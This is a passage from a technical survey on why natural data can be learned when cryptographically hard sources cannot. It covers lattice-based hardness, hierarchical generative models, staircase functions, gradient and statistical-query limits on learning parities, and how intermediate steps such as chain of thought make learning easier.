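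Gaussian inputs make the task much easier, but only up to a point. A known algorithm comes within ε of the best halfspace in time n^(O(1/ε²)), where n is the number of input coordinates. For a fixed ε this is polynomial, though with ε = 0.1 the exponent is of the order of 100. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, show that nobody can improve much on this if *learning with errors* is hard. In that problem, each sample is a linear equation in the entries of a secret vector, with arithmetic modulo a number q and a small random error added. The task is to distinguish such samples from random ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that this takes longer than 2^(n^c) for every constant c below 1. Then, for errors ε that shrink slightly faster than 1/√(log n), the learner needs time at least

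n^(Ω((1/(ε√(log n)))^α))

for every α below 2, until the bound reaches about 2^(n^0.99). Tiegel independently obtained nearly the same bound from his worst-case lattice assumption.

The hard labels depend on a secret vector s. Each point x is labelled by whether the inner product ⟨x, s⟩, rounded down to a whole number, is even or odd, so the labels alternate in thin parallel stripes. Rounding and checking parity plays the same role as arithmetic modulo q in learning with errors. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if learning with errors is hard, no efficient learner can tell these labels from coin tosses. If the stripes are a tenth of a standard deviation wide, a halfspace whose boundary runs through the centre, parallel to the stripes, labels about 52% of points correctly. A learner that reliably found any classifier this accurate could be used to solve learning with errors.

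The striped source is a single-index model with Gaussian inputs, and its hardness is consistent with the theorem of Cornacchia and colleagues about random shifts. "As easy as a linear function" describes how the number of examples grows with the number of coordinates when the label's dependence on the hidden direction is fixed. It allows a constant factor that depends on the shape of that dependence, and for fine stripes the factor is enormous. When the stripes are a tenth of a standard deviation wide, positive and negative labels cancel almost perfectly wherever the centre lies, and the covariance between the label and the hidden direction stays below 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the lattice proofs, the stripes can also become finer as n grows.

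Well-behaved inputs do make learning easier here. Without the Gaussian assumption, learning is hard even when a nearly perfect halfspace exists, whereas the hard Gaussian cases in these proofs are those where the best halfspace barely beats chance. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that for Gaussian inputs, efficient algorithms can reach an error of C times the best halfspace's error, plus ε, for some constant C. That guarantee may be quite useful if a linear rule is right 99.9% of the time, but it is useless for the stripes.

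### Is hardness a measure-zero accident?

Some sources are hard to learn because they lie in a set of measure zero, which a random choice almost never lands in. Short parities have no useful single-bit correlations only when the input bits are balanced, and the parity-like hidden Markov models have determinants of exactly zero. In these cases, constant-size noise makes learning possible.

In the proof by Daniely and colleagues, each hard network is surrounded by a region of weights that give nearly the same outputs. A network with weights drawn at random from that region is still hard with high probability, so the hardness of smoothed networks is not an accident of the kind just described. The region has positive volume, but it can be a tiny fraction of all possible weights. Spielman and Teng point out that small noise reaches only an exponentially small part of the space that an average-case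 analysis covers. A theorem about smoothed hardness therefore shows that hard instances have hard neighbours, but not how often anyone would come across such a neighbourhood.

Noise on the inputs further complicates the artifact view, because it can remove a computational obstacle by destroying the pattern itself. If inputs from the striped source are measured by a sensor whose error is several stripes wide, even unlimited computing power will not recover the labels. The entropy floor rises to nearly one bit per label, and a bounded learner then does about as well as any learner could, despite having learned nothing about the stripes. A small gap between a model's loss and the entropy floor may therefore mean that noise has made the hard structure impossible for any learner to recover.

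### Do real data resemble a smoothed model?

Physical readings with independent instrument error are probably the closest match, but even there the noise enters at a different place than in most of the theorems. Kalai and Teng perturb the input probabilities once and leave every example exact, while an instrument adds a new error to each reading. Their model also requires independent input bits, but neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other, as do neighbouring letters.

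Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume much less about the input distribution. Pixel values are bounded, so rescaled images automatically satisfy the condition on extreme values. The stronger assumptions are about the classifier, which must depend on only a few directions in the input space and keep working when a little noise is added to the input. The second assumption is plausible for object recognition, since a photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat after a little noise in every pixel. But nobody has shown that a good rule for recognizing cats depends on only a few directions in pixel space.

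Smoothed analysis fits text less well because many of the regularities in text are exact. Changing one digit of a long multiplication changes the answer, and changing one character of a program can stop it from running. A theory that requires the learner to match only rules that survive random changes is of little use for such passages.

The result for biased bits still gives a reason to expect that short dependencies in natural data are learnable. Simple statistics fail to reveal a dependence on three or four features only if the features are balanced and independent to high precision, which natural features rarely are. In English text, for example, the letter e makes up about 12% of letters and z less than 0.1%. Balanced, independent bits are most common in the output of systems designed to remove statistical patterns, such as compressors and ciphers. An imbalance as large as the one in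 English letters does not help in learning dependencies that involve dozens of features at once.

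## Hierarchical, local and compositional structure

A learner may still find a dependence on dozens of features if it can find smaller dependencies one at a time and combine them. According to several theories of deep learning, natural data allow this because of how physical and human processes produce them. Ciphers have some of the properties these theories rely on, so those properties cannot be the whole explanation.

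### Low-order interactions in physics

There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades. Specifying an arbitrary rule for recognizing cats would require a separate probability for each image, yet networks with a few million parameters recognize cats well. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) infer that the rules people want to learn are a tiny, special subset of all rules, and they look to physics for the reason.

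Physicists describe a system with an energy function, or Hamiltonian. Up to a constant, the energy of a state x is −ln p(x), so likely states have low energy. The Hamiltonians physicists use are mostly polynomials of degree 2 to 4, although a Hamiltonian could contain products of any number of variables. The interactions are usually local, meaning that each variable interacts only with its neighbours, and they are often the same everywhere.

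These restrictions greatly reduce the number of parameters. For a recording of n air pressures, a quadratic energy function has (n+1)(n+2)/2 parameters, or 501,501 when n = 1,000. About 2,000 remain if only neighbouring moments interact, and 3 remain if the interaction is also the same at all times. A small network can compute such a function, because four neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

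Lin and colleagues distinguish whether a small network can represent a rule from how quickly training finds it, and they address only the first. They also warn that a simple energy function can produce complicated data if the observer sees only some of the variables.

Parity is an example. Let x₁ to x₂₀ be visible bits with values 1 and −1. Hidden variables z₁ to z₁₉ keep a running product of these bits, which ends in a visible z₂₀. The energy

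−3(x₁z₁ + z₁x₂z₂ + z₂x₃z₃ + … + z₁₉x₂₀z₂₀)

has degree 3 and links only neighbours. It makes each z almost always equal to the previous z times the next x. If every variable is visible, a learner can discover the pattern by looking at three neighbours at a time. If z₁ to z₁₉ are hidden, all that remains is that z₂₀ equals the product of the 20 bits about 95% of the time, and no smaller group of visible variables shows any correlation. If the 20 bits lie scattered among a few hundred irrelevant ones, the learner faces noisy parity.

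Lin and colleagues add that data usually come from a sequence of simple steps. For example, about ten cosmological parameters determine the density fluctuations of the early universe. These determine the microwave background, which a satellite turns into about 10^12 measurements. They prove that an observer can work back to the cause by undoing one step at a time, without losing any information that the data still contain. The theorem guarantees that functions for undoing the steps exist, but not that they are fast. A block cipher is also a short sequence of simple steps with few parameters, and nobody knows a fast way to undo it without the key. Lin and colleagues mention cryptography as an effort to defeat pattern-finding. They take the artifact view, expecting but not measuring that drawings, text and music resemble natural data much more than random functions.

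### Trees of hidden causes

Hidden variables do not always make learning hard. *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) gives a model with many layers of hidden variables in which an efficient learning algorithm provably succeeds.

The model imitates evolution. The ancestor at the top of a tree has a string of k letters, such as a DNA sequence. Every node has d children, and each letter passes to a child unchanged with probability λ and otherwise becomes a random letter. A label such as "dog" applies to a node and all its descendants. The learner sees only the strings at the bottom of the tree, with labels on a few of them, and has to label the rest.

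Mossel's algorithm builds the tree from the bottom up. It groups the strings that have the most letters in common, estimates the string of each group's ancestor, and then repeats the process with the estimated ancestors. Once it has the tree, a few labelled examples from different branches are enough to label a whole family.

This works only if enough information survives from one generation to the next. After r generations an ancestor has d^r descendants, and each carries a signal of strength λ^r about a given letter. An average over all of them has a random error of about d^(−r/2). The signal exceeds the error if

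λ^r > d^(−r/2), or equivalently dλ² > 1.

Mossel proves that under this condition the algorithm succeeds with high probability if the strings are long enough. The required length grows only as the logarithm of the number of leaves. With a large alphabet, unrelated strings rarely share a letter by chance, so it is enough for dλ to exceed 1 by a fixed margin.

For instance, with d = 4 and λ = 0.4, dλ² is 0.64 and dλ is 1.6, and the step-by-step algorithm still works if the alphabet is large enough. In the cases Mossel constructs, a "shallow" method, which uses only the frequencies of single letters or small groups of letters under each label, can barely beat guessing, even with unlimited computing time.

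In this model, depth does not make learning computationally hard as long as each generation is similar enough to the one before. Mossel says the models are not appropriate for images or language. The algorithm also assumes the data follow the model exactly, and he leaves open whether standard training methods would find the tree.

### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and his co-authors make a more general proposal. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) calls a function of d variables *compositionally sparse* if it is a composition of simple parts, each with at most a constant number of inputs, and the number of parts is polynomial in d. The sum of a thousand numbers is an example, because a program can add them two at a time.

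Deep networks can represent such functions with relatively few parameters. To reach accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network whose structure matches the function's needs about d·ε^(−2). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the shallow network would need ten billion parameters and the deep one a thousand.

Danhofer and colleagues then prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. Poggio (2025) gives another version of the proof in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a note with the language model GPT-5 also in its byline. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works in steps, and the next content of each memory cell depends only on a few cells and the machine's internal state. Laying out all the steps one after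 another gives a circuit with polynomially many gates, each with at most three inputs.

The theorem is too general to explain why natural data are learnable. Pseudorandom functions are efficiently computable, so they are also compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues accept this. They cite the hardness result based on the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, and say that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning.

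Other critics doubt that compositional sparsity is universal. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) gives the example of a mass moving under the gravity of many others, whose path does not come from a few functions with a few inputs each. But the definition allows polynomially many parts. A simulation repeatedly adds up the forces between pairs of masses and moves each mass a small step, so at a fixed precision and over a fixed time the path is compositionally sparse. The objection does hold against the narrower claim that natural tasks need only a few parts. That claim would be more informative, but it needs evidence. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) offers only a conjecture that the tasks in the standard image collections CIFAR and ImageNet are compositional.

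Compositional structure helps a learner more when the learner can see the intermediate results. Danhofer and colleagues point out that any efficiently computable function can be learned from separate training examples for each of its parts. They suggest that text often supplies such examples, because people write down the steps of an argument or calculation as well as the answer. By contrast, a ciphertext never comes with the intermediate values of the encryption.

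### A local source that is hard to learn

Small parts and a shallow arrangement are still not enough. In 2000 Oded Goldreich proposed a candidate one-way function that later researchers also used as a local pseudorandom generator. The generator starts from a seed of n random bits. For each output bit, it chooses a few seed positions at random, publishes them, and applies a fixed rule to the bits there. In 2003 Mossel, Shpilka and Trevisan studied a rule with five inputs:

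y = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄s₅ (modulo 2)

In learning terms, each example is a list of five positions, its label is the resulting bit, and the seed is the hidden function.

Each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because flipping s₁ alone always flips it. Two output bits are independent unless they share at least three seed bits, which rarely happens. A learner that looks for correlations between pairs of outputs therefore finds almost none.

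An attacker with enough outputs can break this rule. If two outputs multiply the same two seed bits, their sum cancels the product and leaves a linear equation. Among m outputs there are about m²/n² such pairs. For n = 10,000, a million outputs give about 10,000 equations, roughly one per unknown, and Gaussian elimination can then find most of the seed. But 100,000 outputs give only about 100 equations. When m stays well below n^1.5, theorists know of no polynomial-time attack, and for longer outputs they use rules with more inputs. The result that neural networks can stay hard to learn after a small perturbation of their weights assumes that generators of this type are secure.

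Every output here depends on only five hidden causes, so having few causes per observation does not make a source learnable. Locality in the physicist's sense also requires the causes to be close together. Suppose the seed bits lie in a line and each output depends on five adjacent bits. A learner can then recover the seed quickly by moving along the line and tracking the 16 possible values of the last four bits. This method is much less effective in two or three dimensions, because the learner has to track every combination of values along a boundary, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the boundary.

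### Staircase functions

What the generator lacks is a partial pattern that a learner can find first. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, demonstrate the importance of such patterns with two closely related functions of random bits, each equal to 1 or −1. One is the parity x₁x₂⋯x₁₀. The other is the *staircase*

S₁₀ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

which contains the same parity along with shorter products that lead up to it.

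Suppose there are 30 bits and the learner does not know which ten matter. For the parity alone, there are about 30 million possible sets, and a nearly correct set correlates no better with the labels than any other wrong one. For the staircase, the learner can first compare the labels with each of the 30 bits and find that only x₁ correlates with them. It then tries the 29 products of x₁ with another bit, finds x₁x₂, and continues. The whole search takes at most 255 comparisons.

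Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on the staircase and parity functions with the same settings. It learned the staircase almost perfectly but did no better than a trivial predictor on the parity. The network learned the staircase's products in order from shortest to longest.

They also prove a general theorem about functions with the staircase property. A target function, written as a weighted sum of products of bits, has this property if every product of two or more bits contains another product in the sum that is exactly one bit shorter, and if no weight is too large or too small. A network trained one layer at a time can learn such functions in time polynomial in the number of bits, the number of products and the range of the weights. The proof uses an unusual network with quadratic units and sparse random connections, but the experiments used a more standard one.

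*The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that a looser version of the condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks, in an idealized training regime, to learn a function of a few bits from a number of examples proportional to the input size. The paper also conjectures that the number of examples needed grows with the largest "leap", the number of new bits the learner must discover at once, which is ten for a lone parity of ten bits.

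Random biases in the input bits make decision trees learnable in a similar way, by giving weight to the shorter products that serve as steps toward learning the longer ones. Abbe and colleagues list decision trees in this smoothed setting as a special case of their definition.

### The random hierarchy model

The staircase is a formula rather than a model of how data arise. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built the *random hierarchy model*, a data source with both a hierarchy of hidden causes and detectable correlations, and calculated how many examples a learner needs.

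The source starts with one of n_c classes and expands it in L levels:

1. Each class has m alternative expansions, each a string of s symbols from a vocabulary of size v.
2. Each of those symbols also has m alternative expansions into s symbols of the next vocabulary, and so on down to the lowest level.
3. No string is an expansion of two different symbols, so the lowest level always determines the class.

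The rules are chosen at random and then fixed. The learner sees only the class and the lowest-level string, which has d = s^L symbols. In an image, the levels might be a face, its eyes and mouth, and the edges that form them. Two expansions of the same symbol are *synonyms*, because swapping them never changes the class.

Consider n_c = m = v = 8, L = 3 and s = 2. Each input has eight symbols, and producing it takes one expansion at the top level, two at the next and four at the lowest. Each of these seven expansions has eight options, so the number of possible inputs is

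n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)) = 8 · 8⁷ = 16,777,216

A learner can do much better than memorization by first finding synonyms, which are pairs of symbols that stand for the same hidden symbol. Suppose that "ab" and "ef" both stand for the hidden symbol Q. The class affects how often Q appears at a given position, but once Q has appeared, the choice between "ab" and "ef" is random and independent of the class. Both pairs therefore have the same correlations with the class. Pairs that stand for other hidden symbols usually have different correlations, because the rules are random. A learner can sort the 64 possible pairs into eight groups by their class frequencies and replace each pair with its group's name. This shortens the input from eight symbols to four, and the learner can repeat the step.

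The number of examples has to be large enough for these frequencies to stand out from sampling error. Starting from a given class, there are m^L = 512 sequences of choices that lead to a pair at a given position, and mv = 64 possible pairs. Each pair therefore gets about eight sequences on average, with a typical random variation of 1/√8, or 35%. That variation is the signal. In a sample of P examples, a given pair and a given class occur together about P/(n_c·m·v) times, and the relative sampling error is one over the square root of that number. The signal and the error are equal when

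P/(n_c·m·v) = m^L/(m·v), which gives P* = n_c · m^L

For the example, P* is 8 · 8³ = 4,096. With that many examples, each pair occurs with each class about eight times, and the sampling error is also 35%. So a learner needs roughly one in every 4,096 possible inputs. P* grows only polynomially with the input length. With six levels instead of three, inputs have 64 symbols, and P* is about two million out of roughly 6 × 10^57 possible inputs.

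This argument treats the choices as independent, but experiments support its result. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks on many versions of the model and measured how many examples they needed to bring the error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. The number closely followed n_c · m^L. At about the same number of examples, the outputs of the networks' inner layers stopped changing when synonyms were swapped. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable share of all possible inputs.

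In the most informative experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but removed the correlations by choosing rules under which every group of symbols occurs equally often with every class. Deep networks whose layout matched the hierarchy then performed close to chance, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two symbols, two classes and two synonyms, this task is exactly parity. A hierarchy alone is therefore not enough for even these networks to learn.

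For s = 2 and m = v, a rule table is exactly balanced if each higher symbol's expansions use every lower symbol once in each position. A randomly chosen table has about a 6 in 10^33 chance of being balanced when there are eight symbols, and a 2 in 6 chance when there are two. Within this model, exact balance is therefore extremely rare for large vocabularies, which supports the artifact view, and common for very small ones. But the rules behind natural data are not necessarily random, and cryptographers do not choose theirs at random.

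### Extensions to language and scaling

The original model has class labels. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) extends the analysis to language models, which predict the next token from the ones before it. As *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) summarizes the results, a limited training set reveals correlations only up to a certain distance, which acts as an effective context window. More data widens this window, and the loss falls as a power of the amount of data. In later work, giving the rules at one level power-law frequencies also produced a power law for classification but did not change the exponent for next-token prediction. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) treats the random hierarchy model as a simplified probabilistic grammar and uses it to compare transformers,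 the networks behind current language models, with convolutional networks.

*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) studies another artificial language with a hidden tree. To match even simple global statistics, a model that generates text without intermediate reasoning needs a context proportional to the text's length n. If the model can write down intermediate reasoning, about log n bits of reasoning are enough to generate the language exactly. Experiments with transformers agreed with both predictions. This is further evidence that access to intermediate results can matter more than the depth of the hierarchy.

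These languages are artificial, and showing that real text resembles them is harder. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) compares a family of random grammars with two regularities of real languages. Heaps' law says that new words appear more slowly as a text gets longer, and Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The comparison gives estimates of the model's parameters for real languages, but it is weak evidence that real texts come from such grammars. Typing at random, with spaces separating the words, also produces word frequencies close to Zipf's law.

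### Measurements on text and images

More direct evidence comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens in text weakens with distance, and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. From these measurements they predicted, without any adjustable parameters, how fast a model's loss falls with more data. The predictions closely matched results from GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on TinyStories and WikiText.

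A simplified calculation shows how two such measurements can determine the rate. Suppose correlations fall with distance n as n^(−β). With P tokens of training data, the sampling error is about 1/√P, so the model can detect correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as n^(−γ), then the loss approaches its limit as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The match suggests that detectable correlations between pairs of tokens guide learning on ordinary text, as the random hierarchy model predicts. But TinyStories consists of simple stories generated by language models, so it comes from an efficiently computable distribution. WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, is the better test. The measurements are also averages over a whole corpus. If 1% of the characters were digits of hashes, the loss would level off slightly higher but approach that level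 at nearly the same rate.

In 2021, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell measured how sensitive language tasks are to small changes in the input. Their measure counts the separate parts of a text that could each change the label if altered alone. A parity of n bits has the maximum sensitivity, n, and a pseudorandom function changes its value for about half of all single-bit changes. Low sensitivity helps a learner because, on uniformly random bits, a function with average sensitivity 2 has at most a tenth of its squared weight on products of more than 20 bits.

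Across 15 tasks, sensitivity was lower in simple text classification than in the harder tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Sensitivity also predicted where simple models would fail. This supports the idea that many language tasks are far from parity. However, people chose these tasks and could label the examples by reading them. The results do not cover next-token prediction, where the text may include the answer to a long multiplication.

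For images, the lowest level of the hierarchy leaves strong correlations. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and David Field found in 1987 that the power in natural scenes falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so coarse patterns dominate fine ones. Correlations among pixels alone do not make a label learnable, but there is also evidence that small patches carry information about labels. In 2019 Brendel and Bethge trained a network that scores small patches separately and adds up the scores, ignoring how the patches fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct ImageNet category was among its five best guesses for 87.6% of images. If the categories were like the balanced version of the random hierarchy model, separate patches would carry no information about them.

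There is also some evidence that networks use such partial patterns in sequence. Abbe and colleagues cite experiments on many real datasets in which simple networks first fitted a linear classifier and then gradually improved on it. A staircase would produce this behavior, but other structures could too.

Cagnetta and colleagues also apply their formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to the number that modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them in the images, so the agreement shows only that the model is plausible. A proper test would require identifying and counting the synonyms in real photographs.

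## Neural networks trained on parities

When the rules of the random hierarchy model are exactly balanced, its smallest version is parity, and even well-matched deep networks stay near chance on it. A small network can represent any parity, and Gaussian elimination finds the hidden bits from noiseless examples, so the obstacle must be the training method.

### Why the gradient carries so little information

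The *gradient* is a list with one number for each weight in the network, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. Gradient descent estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to predict the parity of a hidden subset of d input bits, where each bit had an even chance of being in the subset. Each network had a hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, enough to represent every such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

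To see why, let h(x) be the target parity, with values 1 and −1, and p(x) the network's output. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is

E[p(x)∇p(x)] − E[h(x)∇p(x)]

where ∇p lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The first term is the same for every target. The second contains, for each weight, the correlation between the target and a fixed function of the input. On uniformly random inputs, different parities are uncorrelated, and no fixed function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own mean square. If ∇p has mean squared length G² and there are |H| possible targets, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared length of at most

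G²/|H|

For parities of d bits, this bound is G²/2^d. With d = 30, the informative part has a typical length of at most G/32,768. A batch of B examples estimates the gradient with a random error of about G/√B, so the error is larger than the informative part unless the batch contains about a billion examples. More layers or units do not help, since the argument holds for any architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a similar bound for functions that oscillate rapidly along a hidden direction, which resemble the striped labels in the lattice-based hardness proofs.

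The bound depends on the number of possible targets, not on the number of bits in each target. With 50 input bits, for instance, there is only one parity of all 50 and only 50 parities that leave out a single bit. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn such almost-full parities perfectly when its starting weights are randomly set to 1 or −1. When the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve, gradient descent with limited precision provably fails on high-degree parities under one standard loss. A small set of targets therefore makes learning possible, but success can still depend on the starting weights.

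### Statistical queries

The same argument applies to every method that learns only from averages. In the *statistical-query* model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average over the source, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) explains that a learner with examples can answer such a query from a sample whose size grows as 1/τ². A gradient computed on a large batch is a list of such averages.

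When the input distribution is known, every query reduces to estimating the correlation between the target and some function of the input. Any one function can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² parities. If every query is answered with zero, each one rules out at most 1/τ² parities. With τ = 0.01, a query rules out at most 10,000 of the about one billion parities of 30 bits, so the learner needs more than 100,000 queries. For 100 bits, it needs more than 10^26.

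Reyzin states the general result in terms of the *statistical-query dimension*, the largest number D such that the class contains D functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/D. A learner with tolerance τ needs at least (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries to do better than chance by a margin of about τ. The class of parities on n bits has dimension 2^n.

Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it combines individual examples exactly. It fails when labels are noisy, whereas Kearns proved that any efficient statistical-query learner can be adapted to tolerate noisy labels.

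In principle, gradient descent can exceed the limit too. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that a network trained on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. The starting weights must be specially built to act as a program, and the training steps supply that program with examples. Because the network only imitates efficient learners, it still cannot learn pseudorandom functions. Training with large batches and a little noise in the gradient cannot imitate every efficient learner, whatever the starting weights.

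Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that what a network can learn depends on batch size and gradient precision. If the computer rounds gradients to multiples of ρ, a network trained on batches smaller than 1/(8ρ) can still imitate any efficient learner, because the average gradient retains traces of single examples. With batches much larger than log(n)/ρ², rounding erases those traces and training is no more powerful than learning from statistical queries. When ρ = 1/1024, the first limit is 128 examples, an ordinary batch size, so practical training may fall under it. However, nobody starts from weights that encode Gaussian elimination, and random starting weights give no comparable guarantee.

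### Sparse parities and hidden progress

Training succeeds when the hidden set is small. With 50 input bits, there are 19,600 possible parities on three bits, about 10 billion on ten bits, and about 10^15 across all sizes. To learn a parity on k of n bits, a learner that uses only noisy averages needs on the order of n^k queries, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the target.

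Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities of k bits among n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 configurations of simple networks, with batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. For every combination of settings, at least one learning rate led to perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the statistical-query limit.

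These successes are compatible with the 2017 failure at 30 bits. The largest problem in the main grid of experiments, finding four hidden bits among 30, has 27,405 possible targets, while the 2017 task had about a billion. Barak and colleagues also found that the exponent worsened on larger problems, so extrapolating from the small cases may underestimate the difficulty of finding ten hidden bits.

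In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly to zero. The evidence is against the networks having searched blindly until they happened on the answer. Blind search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on the examples. Beyond a certain point, widening the network did not speed up learning, although it would if each unit were a separate blind search.

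The analysis of a single ReLU unit shows how training can make progress before the error falls. Suppose there are 51 input bits, the target is a parity on four of them, and all weights start at 1. The gradient for each weight is then, up to sign, the average of

h(x) · xᵢ · [1 if the sum of the bits is positive, otherwise 0]

Multiplying the parity by xᵢ leaves a product of three bits if xᵢ is one of the four hidden bits, and a product of five otherwise. The sign of a sum correlates more with short products than with long ones, so the gradient is about 0.00115 in size for the hidden bits and 0.00007 for the rest. About 400,000 examples bring the random error down to 0.00115, and a few million separate the two groups clearly. For a two-bit parity, the gradient for the hidden bits is 0.056, and about 160 examples bring the random error down to that size.

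The difference between hidden and irrelevant bits is present from the first step, but it takes time to affect the predictions. Barak and colleagues analyze a simplified network for three-bit parities that multiplies three weighted sums, each over a separate block of inputs containing one hidden bit. If all weights start at 1, the three relevant weights grow at a rate equal to their square, while the others stay put on average. A relevant weight w then follows

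w(t) = 1/(1 − t)

Growing from 1 to 10 takes w 0.9 units of time, and reaching 100 takes only 0.09 more. Until w stands out from the combined effect of the irrelevant inputs in its block, the network barely beats chance. In the ordinary networks, too, measurements of how far the weights had moved showed steady progress while the error curve was still flat.

When the networks trained repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples, some memorized those examples first and learned to predict new ones only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. Parities remain a standard way to study grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), for example, uses the parity of three hidden bits among 40.

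### Supplying the intermediate steps

Long parities are much easier to learn when the data contain partial results. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on groups of k pictures, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the k slopes. For larger k, the network made no progress in 20,000 steps when trained on this label alone, but it learned within 2,500 steps when it also had a label for each picture.

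Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, applied the idea to text-like sequences. The hidden set contained half the input bits. After each input, the training data listed the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. A transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, easily learned the task for 32-bit inputs. Without the intermediate parities, it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

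Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain the effect for a one-layer transformer. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate results that a model writes before its answer. A parity on 32 of 64 bits has about 1.8 × 10^18 possible hidden sets, but the first intermediate result depends on only two bits, and there are 2,016 pairs. If we multiply the two bits in a pair by the intermediate result and add up the products over 100,000 examples, the correct pair gives exactly 100,000, because its product is always 1. A wrong pair gives a random sum, typically around 300 in size. This difference appears in the gradient, so training raises the transformer's weights on the two correct positions. Each later step combines earlier results in the same way, so it is also a search over pairs.

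Kim and Suzuki prove that, given somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient update is enough with *teacher forcing*, which includes the correct earlier steps in the input during training. In their experiments with 64 bits, training on the final answer alone failed. When the network had to build on its own intermediate results, supervising those results did not produce correct final answers either, because mistakes in early steps made the later ones useless. Teacher forcing solved the problem, as did a filter that ignored later steps until the earlier ones were informative.

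The network was built for this task, with attention that depended only on position and a fixed unit that turned the average of two bits into their product. The theorem therefore shows how intermediate steps make the relevant positions easy to find, but it doesn't show that the network would discover the multiplication rule.

At test time the model has to use its own steps. Wies and colleagues prove that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, the answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

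They also prove that recurrent networks can efficiently learn any polynomial-time function if the training data include the output of every gate in a circuit that computes it. Danhofer and colleagues point out that the same is true of learning in general. This includes even pseudorandom functions, whose security depends on the internal values staying hidden.

### How often does text show the steps?

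Worked solutions, proofs and program traces show intermediate steps, but a price, an election result or a doctor's diagnosis usually appears without the process that led to it. Neither Wies and colleagues nor Kim and Suzuki measured how common intermediate steps are in natural text, so their theorems do not establish how much of that text is easier to learn because of them.

The size of the gaps between steps matters as much as whether the text includes steps at all. In the 64-bit example, suppose the text skips the parities of pairs of hidden bits and shows only those of groups of four. The learner then has to search 635,376 sets for the first step instead of 2,016. If the smallest group has eight bits, it has to search 4.4 billion. Human authors skip steps that their readers can fill in, but a network may not be able to discover those steps. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant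 number of intermediate results could give a comparable advantage.

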